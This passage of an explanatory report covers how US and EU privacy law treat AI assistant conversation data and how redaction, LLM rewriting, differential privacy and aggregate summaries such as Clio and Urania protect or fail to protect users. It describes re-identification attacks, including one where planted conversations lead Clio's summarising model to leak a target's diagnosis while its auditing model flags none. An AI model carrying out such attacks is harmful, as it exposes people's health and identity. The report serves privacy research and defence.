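Privacy law in the United States varies by state, and California's is among the broadest. The California Consumer Privacy Act protects the state's residents and applies to businesses above certain thresholds. Its definition of personal information settles several questions that the GDPR leaves to courts.

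The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information as information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or could reasonably be linked to one, directly or indirectly. Its examples include browsing history, search history, and information about how a person interacts with a website, application or advertisement. Session times, features used and ratings of answers clearly belong to this last group. Cookies, IP addresses, device identifiers and customer numbers also count as identifiers, as do "probabilistic" identifiers, which recognise a person or device with a probability above 50%. The Act therefore writes into law much of what the EDPB derives from its fingerprint example.

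California's definition of personal information is wider in one respect because it includes information about households. If a mother and daughter in California shared an account, the business could not avoid the law by showing that it did not know which of them was typing.

Inferences are on the list too, if a business draws them from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see such inferences even when the business produced them internally. Courts usually give the attorney general's opinions weight but are not bound by them. The 2022 opinion would cover an advertising label such as "interested in legal services", and probably much of a memory file.

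The state has already enforced these rules against the sharing of titles. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle accusations by the attorney general. One was that it sent advertisers identifiers for readers along with the titles of articles that suggested those readers had a particular illness. Because Healthline settled, no court ruled on the accusations. The trackers on assistants' websites collected conversation titles in much the same way.

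### When California accepts data as deidentified

A business can take data outside the definition by making it "deidentified". In California this is a legal category with conditions, and not just a description of what someone has done to the data. It must not be reasonably possible to use the information to infer things about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The business must also do the following:

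1. take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the information with a consumer or household;
2. commit publicly to keep it in deidentified form and not to try to reidentify it, except to test its own methods;
3. bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

Promises thus matter more in California than in the EU, where the EDPB gives a contract little weight unless technical safeguards support it. But California still requires the data to pass the factual test as well. If a provider stored the hydrologist's sessions under a permanent code, promising never to look her up would not make them deidentified, because the code would still link them to her.

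### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It has no general statutory definition of personal data. In practice, it asks what a company told people, what it did, and whether this could harm them.

FTC staff wrote in a July 2024 post that hashing does not make data anonymous, because companies can use the hash of an email address to follow a person or device over time. The staff do not consider data anonymous if someone can use it to single out or target a user, which is close to the EDPB's principle. The post is guidance, but it describes real cases. In one, the counselling service BetterHelp had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, and the FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook could match them to accounts.

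The FTC also acted against Avast over the browsing histories that the Czech authority had examined. According to its complaint, Jumpshot sold data to more than 100 companies. The records had no names, but they included a lasting identifier for each browser, page addresses, exact times, device type and rough location. One sample included a study of breast cancer symptoms and a dating site link containing the member's number. Under its contract with Jumpshot, the advertising group Omnicom could combine the histories with data from other brokers, user by user.

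Avast had promised to share such data only in anonymous and aggregate form. It agreed to pay $16.5 million, to stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising, and to delete the data it had given to Jumpshot along with any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it. The order became final in June 2024. It binds Avast and serves as a warning to other companies, but Avast settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no judge ruled that the histories were identifiable.

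The FTC has so far approached AI assistants through a study. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

### The same sessions under three regimes

Suppose the provider deletes the hydrologist's name and email address from its usage data. The remaining data are sessions on weekday evenings, a phone and a work laptop, a rough location and a thumbs-down rating. In the table, she is assumed to be protected by each regime in turn.

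| Regime | Sessions still linked by a lasting code | Code, IP address and device details deleted, sessions mixed with other users' | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Personal data for the provider | Anonymous if nobody has a realistic way to link a session to her | Binding case law on consent strings; draft guidance on fingerprints |
| California | Personal information | Deidentified if the link is gone and the provider meets the three conditions | Binding statute |
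| FTC | Misleading to call it anonymous | Depends on what the provider promised and whether anyone could still target her | Settlements and staff guidance |

The regimes treat the lasting code almost alike, but they differ more over sharing the mixed sessions. If the provider sent these to a university without a contract, California would not consider them deidentified, however little they revealed. In the EU, the missing contract would hardly matter if the university had no means of identifying the user. The FTC would mainly consider whether the provider had told its users that it never shares such data.

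## Removing identifying details from conversation text

Deleting a name from usage data is easy because the name has its own field. In a conversation it can be anywhere, so software has to find it before anyone can remove it. Suppose the hydrologist, here under an invented name, writes this to her assistant:

> I'm Marta Keller, the hydrologist at the Arvel water authority, and I've just finished its new flood model. On 12 March a judge decides whether my daughter Lena lives with me or with her father, Jonas. I have Addison's disease and must take my tablets at noon. Can I ask the court for a break? My number is 0555 013 447.

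The simplest tools use pattern rules, which search for text with a regular format. A rule for phone numbers would find the phone number, and a rule for dates would find 12 March. Neither would find "Marta Keller", because names have no fixed format. The phone rule would also miss the number if she spelled out the digits as words.

A trained entity recogniser is a model that has learned from labelled examples which words are names, places or organisations. It looks at the surrounding words, so it can tell that "Keller", also the German word for a cellar, is a surname here. Microsoft's Presidio and Azure tools combine recognisers with pattern rules. If such a tool made no mistakes, it might produce this:

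> I'm PERSON, the hydrologist at ORGANISATION, and I've just finished its new flood model. On DATE a judge decides whether my daughter PERSON lives with me or with her father, PERSON. I have Addison's disease and must take my tablets at noon. Can I ask the court for a break? My number is PHONE.

Suppose a hydrologist tells an AI assistant about a flood model she recently built for a water authority. Even with every name removed from the conversation, her former husband would recognise her immediately, and a stranger could search for hydrologists who have recently done such work.

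A language model can rewrite the text instead of masking words in it. Asked to change anything that might identify the writer, it might return:

> I have a family court hearing soon and must take medication at a fixed time of day. Can I ask the court for a break?

This version keeps the question but removes almost everything about her. The result depends heavily on the model and its instructions, and a less careful rewrite could easily have kept "hydrologist".

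*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents a more thorough way to rewrite text, using two models. The first guesses traits such as the writer's age, job and location, and identifies the clues it used. The second removes those clues or makes them vaguer. These steps repeat until the first model can no longer guess the traits or the rounds reach a set limit.

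### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the model it says it uses to clean conversations before contractors read them. It is a trained recogniser small enough to run on a laptop. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight kinds of item it is designed to detect: names of private individuals (including usernames), addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

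None of these categories covers jobs, employers, illnesses or family circumstances. Even if Privacy Filter worked perfectly, it would probably leave in "the hydrologist at the Arvel water authority", which may describe only one person. This is partly intentional, since OpenAI trained the model to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person.

The table shows how well it found its target items. In the single-sentence tests, a clue is a phrase such as "my home phone number is".

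| Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General collection of artificial texts, after corrections | 98% | 97% |
| Artificial legal and medical questions | 80% | 41% |
| Single sentences with a clue before the item | 86% | 95% |
| Single sentences with a clue after the item | 71% | 87% |
| Items without any clue | 58% | 82% |
| Numbers written out as words | 67% | 72% |

OpenAI emphasises the result in the first row. Its corrections cover about 10,000 items that the filter had flagged but that were not labelled in the collection. Another OpenAI model classified these as real personal details, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 they checked. The corrections raised precision by about three percentage points and hardly changed recall.

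The legal and medical questions are closer to what the hydrologist types, and the filter missed a fifth of the identifying material in them. Its precision was low partly because the labels in that collection cover only the person asking, while the filter also flags other people. Further training on a tenth of the collection's training examples raised both its precision and the share of identifying material it caught to 96%. OpenAI internally uses a version it has trained further, so the published model's results may not reflect how well the company cleans real chats.

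Some identifiers are hard to find because their meaning depends on an earlier passage. In one test, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The further apart the two passages were, the more often the filter missed the number. The filter can also miss initials, uncommon names and names that follow unfamiliar regional conventions.

Even a small error rate matters in a long conversation history. If the hydrologist's conversations contained 100 direct identifiers and a tool had an independent 2% chance of missing each one, there would be an 87% chance that it missed at least one. OpenAI warns users not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends keeping human review for sensitive fields such as medicine and law.

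### What an attacker can still work out

High recall does not show that nobody could still identify the writer, so several research teams have attacked the cleaned text directly.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) built profiles from US census records, added invented names and contact details, and had a language model turn them into transcripts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. They cleaned the texts with 12 tools and asked GPT-4.1 to recover the details. They counted a person as identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or enough ordinary details that fewer than five people in the United States would be expected to share them.

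Staab and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, acting as the attacker, could infer eight traits of the people behind 426 Reddit profiles, which is less demanding than naming them.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker whose position is closest to the former husband's. The attacker knows three facts from someone's conversation, worded differently from the original, and uses a search program to find that conversation in a cleaned collection. The test used conversations from WildChat and patient descriptions from medical exam questions.

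All three teams tested Azure and the adversarial rewriting method. The percentages measure different kinds of success, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Attack | Original text | After Azure | After adversarial rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people from plainly stated details in artificial texts | 100% | 22% | 2% to 56%, depending on the list of traits |
| Inferring traits of Reddit users | 87% | 66% | 42% after five rounds |
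| Finding a WildChat conversation from three facts | 97% | 82% | 65% |

Azure's 22% was the best result among the 12 tools, which averaged 44%, but Azure achieved it partly by deleting harmless words. The average rose to 69% when the texts gave details in unusual forms, such as slang or partly masked numbers. When the texts only implied the details, cleaning them slightly reduced the share of people the attacker identified, from 32% to 28%.

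The more ordinary details a text contained, the less the tools helped. When a text contained nine such details and no direct identifiers, Krčo and colleagues could still identify 60% of people after Presidio had cleaned it. These rates are estimates based on census data, and they would be lower for a random group because the researchers deliberately chose people whose details were rare.

The results for adversarial rewriting vary widely because they depend on the list of traits given to the software. Only 2% of people remained identifiable when the software had the exact list of what the texts contained, compared with 44% when it had a random five of the 15 traits and 56% when it had Presidio's standard list. Someone cleaning the hydrologist's chats would not have the exact list. If the list included "occupation", the software would remove her job, but probably not the fact that she had just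 finished a flood model.

Xin and colleagues also measured how much of a record's content an attacker could recover after finding the match. Azure's tool removed very little from the medical descriptions, leaving 74% of the information exposed, compared with 85% in the untouched text.

Anyone who can search the web has a further advantage. Wen and Li masked names, organisations and similar items in a sample of their artificial interviews that models had been able to identify. Of these, 85.3% were still identified by at least one of their attackers. Any single attacker's rate would be lower, but an outsider can also try several models. Replacing the details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the attackers' average accuracy. But several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. If a tool moved the hydrologist's flood model to another river, such an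 attacker might ignore the river and find her through the remaining details.

### What the text loses

Masking leaves gaps that make a text unpleasant to read. In a study by Staab and colleagues, 50 participants rated the readability of adversarially rewritten comments at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for comments masked by Azure. Rewriting also preserved the meaning better, and each round cost less than four US cents per comment.

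For more technical material, rewriting can remove information a reader needs. Xin and colleagues gave a language model medical exam questions with patient descriptions. The model answered 69% correctly with the original descriptions, 67% after Azure had removed identifying details from them, 62% after adversarial rewriting, and 44% with no descriptions at all.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the most realistic comparison of safety and usefulness. It uses 53 of the interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published. An AI agent had already traced each of them to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. The paper's own method, AURA, first has a model search the web to find which details in each interview could lead to the speaker. It adds these to a standard list of eight traits, masks the risky passages, and writes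 several replacements for them. It then chooses the version that reveals least, with usefulness only breaking ties.

Three models with web search then tried to re-identify the speakers. The last column shows how many connections between a speaker's background and their statements could still be recovered from the text.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
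| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Adversarial rewriting with eight fixed traits | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA with traits found by web search | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |

The detailed instructions left more speakers identifiable than the brief ones did, possibly because they specified what to preserve as well as what to change. Li and colleagues also tried replacing words at random. At the strongest setting, no speakers were identifiable, but none of the measured information survived.

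AURA's advantage seems to come mainly from searching each interview for the details that matter. When the researchers limited it to the eight fixed traits, attackers identified between 3 and 14 speakers. This fits the results from *RAT-Bench*, where the success of adversarial rewriting depended on its list.

### Can redaction make a long history anonymous?

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that removing private information from free text cannot guarantee privacy. Private information has no clear boundaries, and whether a phrase identifies someone depends on context that a tool may not have. A tool therefore either leaves in revealing details or deletes so much that the text becomes useless.

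For example, if the hydrologist asks whether her model treats a tributary correctly, the answer depends on the shape of the river, the rainfall and the position of the town. An engineer would need these details to judge the assistant's reply, but they would also let a stranger identify the hydrologist.

Longer chat histories make this worse because even vague details can identify someone in combination. Suppose a rewriting model replaces each of her rare traits, shared by one user in 200, with a vaguer one shared by one in 20, such as "environmental work" for her profession or "a chronic illness" for Addison's disease. If the traits are independent, seven vague ones would match an average of 0.8 other users in a billion, about as few as four rare ones. A year of chats could easily reveal seven. Rewriting each conversation separately would not prevent this if a code still linked them all.

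Rewriting also does little to hide which conversations come from the same person. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* tested one tool that replaces identifiers and smooths out habits such as emoji and catchphrases, and another that changes the writing style. Neither made it much harder to link anonymous prompts to a user's earlier chats, probably because both tools keep the subject of the conversation and people return to the same subjects.

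The argument is weaker for short conversations, where the useful details often differ from the identifying ones. A contractor grading the answer about a break in the hearing needs only the two rewritten sentences. In the interview test, AURA kept about three quarters of the information while protecting most of the speakers.

A supporter of redaction can also point out that the law does not require a text to be safe from everyone. Suppose the provider rewrites individual conversations with a strong model, removes every link between them, and lets ten university researchers read them on its own computers, without being able to copy them or search the web. Under paragraph 89 of the EDPB's draft, if security is proper, only authorised people count as having access. Zaman and Garimella, who found that models could infer users' country and gender from cleaned chats, recommend similar precautions: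 controlled access, agreements that forbid identification and profiling, and repeated checks of what a model can still infer.

According to paragraph 90, restricted access is not enough by itself, because the provider still has to consider what the authorised readers could do. One of the ten might remember an unusual phrase and look it up at home, but good rewriting would have removed most such phrases. For separate, fairly short conversations and a small group of readers, rewriting and restricted access together could plausibly make the chance of identification insignificant.

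The same rewriting would not be enough for a public release. The 53 identifiable interviews came from a collection of 1,250. If attackers could still identify seven speakers after rewriting, and no one else in the collection, that would be 0.6% of the collection. At that rate, they would identify 56 people in a release of 10,000 similar interviews. Even the best result, in which none of the 53 speakers were identified, is compatible with a true rate of about 6% for interviews of this kind. Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they expect stronger models may identify people that current models miss.

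They also didn't test anything like a year of the hydrologist's chats. Each interview was a single conversation, while her history would give an attacker hundreds of chances to find a detail the software had missed. On the present evidence, a provider could reasonably argue that some rewritten conversations are anonymous for a particular recipient, but it would struggle to argue the same for a complete history.

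### Why the draft guidelines restrict the word "de-identified"

Under paragraph 40 of the EDPB's draft, the GDPR's duty of transparency means that controllers should not describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable. A company that anonymises personal data must also explain clearly that it is doing so and that the result will fall outside the GDPR.

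The hydrologist would probably take "de-identified" to mean that nobody can tell the text is hers. She might then see no point in objecting to its use or asking for a copy, although she would still have those rights if she were identifiable. She might also tell the assistant more than she otherwise would.

The rule creates a difficulty for companies that use one privacy policy everywhere, because California's law sets its own conditions for calling data "deidentified". A company can avoid the problem by describing what it does, for example, by saying that it removes names and contact details before reviewers read a conversation but that the remaining text may still reveal who wrote it.

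Even with a more accurate label, the company needs a legal basis to anonymise personal data (paragraph 38), and it also needs an Article 9 exception for the hydrologist's message because the message mentions her illness. The company should keep records of how it anonymised the data and tested the result (paragraph 41). For conversations, those tests would have to include attempts to identify the writers, since a tool can remove every name and still leave "the hydrologist" who has "just finished its new flood model".

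## Publishing statistics instead of conversations

A provider can show how people use its assistant without releasing their conversations. It could keep the hydrologist's message about her medication on its own servers and publish only the share of conversations that concern court hearings. That figure contains no name for a filter to miss and no flood model for a stranger to look up. But providers usually publish many figures at once, often with descriptions written by a language model, and both the figures and the descriptions can reveal more than the provider intended.

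### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic studies conversations with Claude using a system called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. For the hydrologist's message, the steps might be as follows:

1. **Extract features.** A model reads the conversation and answers fixed questions about it, with instructions to omit private details. It might write that the user wants to know whether a court will allow a break for medication.
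2. **Cluster.** A program turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings. Hers might join several hundred other questions about attending court.
3. **Drop small clusters.** The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. The title might be "Practical questions about court hearings".
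5. **Audit.** A model checks each description and removes the group if the description seems to reveal private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the counts, but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify even a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. In their audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group contained private information. The system sorted 94% of about 19,500 artificial conversations into the right broad topics.

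Only the third step is a fixed rule. The others depend on software correctly judging what a conversation is about and which details would identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a formal privacy guarantee is difficult because Clio produces free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers to catch each other's mistakes.

The model's judgement also affects whether the statistics are right. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed studies of about 250,000 conversations each and received only the totals. A badly worded question could lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the originals to catch the mistake. For example, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one.

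### OpenAI's fixed categories

For its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI chose the categories in advance. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the method: software removed personal details, then language models labelled the messages using five lists, the longest with 333 labels. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, no human read the messages, and researchers worked in a "data clean room", a secure system that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

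Fixed labels limit what a model can reveal. The model might put the hydrologist's message in the wrong category, but it cannot add a sentence about Addison's disease to the published results. The minimum of 100 users is an exact rule that anyone with access can check. However, the minimum applies to each figure separately, and a reader can combine figures.

### How totals can expose one person

The EDPB's draft guidelines illustrate this in paragraph 76. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report states that the company has six engineers, and that five of them form a team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone who has both documents can subtract one total from the other and learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, even though neither document mentions an individual salary.

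The same subtraction works on an assistant's statistics, even with a minimum group size. Suppose the provider reports that 141 users in the hydrologist's region asked about Addison's disease, and that 140 of them work outside the water industry. Both groups have more than 100 people, but the difference is one person who works in the water industry. If few people in the region work in that industry, a colleague might guess who it is.

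Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the published ones. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the third figure, readers can infer that one conversation shows high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable when readers learn only that an unidentified person was frustrated, but the withheld category could also be a diagnosis.

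Learning that a person's data was used at all can reveal something about them. In the draft's example, someone works out that a man called Alex was in the data behind a table about a rowing club, and so learns that he is a member. If the provider published statistics about users of a support service for people with Addison's disease, learning that the hydrologist was among them would reveal her illness.

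Checking every possible combination is impractical because the provider doesn't know which other figures a reader has. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any published result can depend on one person, whatever else the reader knows.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose D is a dataset that includes one particular record, and D′ is the same dataset without it. M is the procedure that produces the published result, with some randomness built in, and S is any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

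Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value gives more protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and in the simplest version it is zero.

If each record holds all of one person's data, then at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, including that person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose the provider's procedure would have a 10% chance of publishing a certain table if the hydrologist had never used the assistant. With her data included, the chance must be between about 3.7% and 27%. Someone who sees the table can't be sure that she contributed to it, because the same table could have appeared without her.

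The table shows the limits for several values of epsilon. Its last column assumes that a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her data was included.

| Epsilon | Largest change in a result's probability | Most certain the reader can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 12 | 163,000 times | 99.999% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | Practically certain |

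These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less, but the limits at the bottom of the table guarantee almost no protection.

The simplest way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to a count. At an epsilon of 1, the noise is usually no more than two in either direction. The provider might then publish 142 instead of 141 in the first table, and 139 instead of 140 in the second, so the subtraction would give three instead of one. Each group's size would still be almost exactly right. But the two tables together have an epsilon of 2, because the limits add up when a provider publishes several results from the same data. Providers therefore divide a total limit, called a privacy budget, among all the figures they want to release.

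Differential privacy does not prevent readers from learning about people in general, for example that most people with Addison's disease take tablets at fixed times.

### Protecting a conversation or a user

The formula doesn't define a record, which could be one conversation or everything a user ever wrote. The difference matters most for people who use an assistant often.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied differential privacy to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups without reading any prompts or looking at any images. The privacy guarantee for each conversation had an epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of zero across the whole study.

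This protects a single conversation very strongly, since including it can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. For someone with 25 such conversations, the limits add up to an epsilon of 1. For someone with 300, they add up to 12, which is close to no guarantee. These totals are worst cases. If the 300 conversations had nothing in common, a reader would probably learn far less about the user than the limit allows. But people tend to return to the same subjects, as the hydrologist does with her illness and the custody case.

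Random sampling helps explain how epsilon could be so low. Most conversations never enter the sample, so an outsider cannot know whether a particular one affected the result. If a provider sampled one conversation in 100 and analysed the sample with an epsilon of 1.6, the overall epsilon for each conversation would be about 0.04. This benefit disappears if the outsider knows which conversations were sampled.

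A provider could protect each user, rather than each conversation, by limiting how many conversations a user contributes. If it took one conversation at random from each user, protecting the conversation would also protect the user, but the results would describe the average user and give less weight to heavy users. Without a limit, the noise added to the statistics would have to be large enough to hide the most active user's entire history.

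### What Urania adds, and what it costs

Google's Urania, the system behind the Gemini study, produces written descriptions like Clio's but with a formal guarantee. It does this by controlling what information reaches the model that writes them (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025).

Urania finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private method and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. A model picks up to five keywords, from a list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining group. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most frequent keywords, and gives only these to the model that writes the group's description.

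The last model receives noisy keywords, such as "court", "hearing" and "medication", but no conversations or summaries of them. Its output can reveal nothing about the hydrologist beyond what those keywords reveal, so the guarantee holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. In Clio, such a failure could expose her.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. The table gives the share of the simplified system's topics that Urania also found. The epsilon values are totals for all the steps, including the choice of keywords.

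| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting has an epsilon of 5, and it reduced the number of topic groups from about 3,700 to 300. Noise affects rare topics most, because a few extra or missing conversations make little difference to a group of 10,000 but can hide a group of 20. Questions about Addison's disease would probably disappear long before questions about programming.

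The remaining descriptions were not obviously worse. A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when it scored them separately, both systems' descriptions averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is little evidence that either system's were good.

In the Gemini study, Tucker-Ray and colleagues found hundreds of groups with a far smaller epsilon, which suggests that adding noise hides less detail in larger datasets. They had millions of conversations, and the noise needed to protect one conversation does not grow with the size of the dataset. But they did not compare their groups with groups produced without noise, so the study does not show how many rare uses they missed.

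### Invented records instead of real ones

A provider can also publish synthetic data, which is artificial data that resembles the real data. The EDPB does not treat synthetic data as automatically anonymous. Under paragraph 82 of its draft, the data fails the inference test if someone can use it to learn something specific and meaningful about a real person. This could happen if the software that generates the data copies an unusual record, such as that of a hydrologist with Addison's disease and a custody case.

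*SHIP*, a system from Google (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), uses differential privacy to limit this risk. It starts with the questions analysts want to answer, such as which symptoms users mention and which tests doctors suggest for each. A model turns the questions into the columns of a table and sorts each conversation into categories. The system then counts how often categories occur together, adds noise, and generates a table of invented rows that matches the noisy counts.

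Chen and colleagues tested this on WildChat. An AI agent using SHIP's tables answered questions with fixed answers more accurately than one using the best competing method, by an average of 12.7 percentage points. The tables also preserve connections that separate totals lose, such as the one between a symptom and a test.

But SHIP generates rows of categories, not conversations. An analyst could learn from them how often people ask about medication and court hearings together, but not how they word the question or whether the assistant's answer was good. SHIP also did poorly on questions about long conversations that move between topics. An analyst could use artificial conversations to answer such questions, but they would have to reproduce far more detail from the originals, and every detail that depends on real users takes up part of the privacy budget.

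### An attack on summaries without a guarantee

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal one person's secret. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. Before Clio runs, the attacker has conversations with the assistant designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the summarising model repeat what the target wrote. These planted conversations count towards the minimum group size, so the minimum offers little protection.

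The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's. They tested 100 targets, one at a time, by adding artificial medical conversations to 1,000 conversations from WildChat, and ran the test with models from four families. An attacker who guessed from the known facts without seeing any summaries was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Diagnoses guessed correctly | Targets with a confident guess | Confident guesses that were right |
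|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The last two columns matter most. With the Claude models, the attack failed for most people, but the attacker knew when it had worked. That kind of confidence matters under the EDPB's draft.

In a further test, in which the attacker knew five symptoms, the summaries revealed 163 diagnoses, and Clio's auditing model flagged none of them as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of these summaries the best privacy rating, partly on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information.

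The attack succeeded less often on larger datasets. With the Claude models and five known symptoms, it revealed the diagnosis of 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% a serious failure, because the attack revealed those people's diagnoses with certainty.

They also attacked a version of Urania. At an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. At an epsilon of 50, between 58% and 100% were right. These are very weak privacy settings, so Urania would probably protect people better at a sensible epsilon.

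### Could someone do this to Anthropic?

Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the period a study covers only after that period ends, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, then pass automated checks and a human review of every description.

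Sampling is the strongest of these defences. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needed 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 50,000. The target's conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being included, which the attacker could not raise. In the experiment, the target's conversation was always included.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious groups already run networks of accounts on a large scale, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. Both points weaken Anthropic's argument about timing and effort, but neither changes how likely the target is to be in the sample. The attack is therefore a much better reason to distrust the model's audit than to think that someone has already extracted diagnoses from Anthropic's published data.

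Anthropic also asked a laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify people in the data from the three outside studies. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on offer, and could not identify anyone. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description had kept phrases from the project's text. Anthropic plans to require larger groups and to reduce such copying.

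The auditors assumed that an attacker has only publicly available information, so they did not test what the hydrologist's former husband could find, although he can download the published data like anyone else. He would learn nothing from a title such as "Practical questions about court hearings". But if a description mentioned flood models and Addison's disease, he would recognise her at once, while the auditors might see only a rare combination of topics.

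### Do published statistics pass the legal tests?

Ordinary totals about large groups should usually pass. They contain no individual records, so the isolation and linkage tests are easy to meet. The EDPB also notes in paragraph 86 that many identification techniques work less well on averages and similar figures. If the provider reports that 5% of users ask about legal matters, nobody can learn anything about the hydrologist from that figure.

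For narrow groups and overlapping tables, the inference test is the main obstacle. A minimum group size alone is not enough to pass it, and if a model wrote the descriptions, the provider also has to check the text. Anthropic assesses its releases against the EDPB's three draft tests, and on the evidence so far its published groups probably pass for most readers. That evidence comes from trials that failed to identify anyone, and better techniques might succeed. The EDPB therefore recommends a safety margin, which is especially sensible for published data because the provider can't take it back.

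Differential privacy gives a provider a stronger argument. A low epsilon ensures that the results would be nearly as likely without a person's data. The EDPB's check tests for this by recreating the dataset without anything that relates to the person. Urania's guarantee, however, covers only one conversation, so to rely on it for someone like the hydrologist, the provider would need a low epsilon for her whole history.

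The provider's own logs remain personal data even after it publishes anonymous statistics about them, so the hydrologist could still ask for a copy of her conversations.

The intermediate results can be personal data too. In the copy of Clio that used Claude models, 49% of the short summaries from the first step still mentioned the target's disease, although the model was told to leave out identifying details. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports results for groups, but the company produced them by linking survey answers to user identifiers and comparing heavy users' answers with their activity on the service.

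## Deletion, short retention and restricted access

A provider that publishes only noisy statistics still has the hydrologist's conversations on its servers, under her name. It can protect them by keeping them for less time and letting fewer people read them. Both measures limit what a hacker, a court or the company's future managers could do with the conversations, though neither makes them anonymous for the provider.

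### How long the services keep conversations

The table combines OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* with Christakis's comparison. Christakis's figures for Grok date from February 2026. A dash means neither the provider's page nor Christakis gives a retention period.

| Kind of record | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
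|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes them | – |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | – | Up to 30 days | About 30 days |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | – | About 30 days |
| Chats used for training | – | – | Up to 5 years, de-identified | – |
| Chats that people have reviewed | – | Up to 3 years | – | – |
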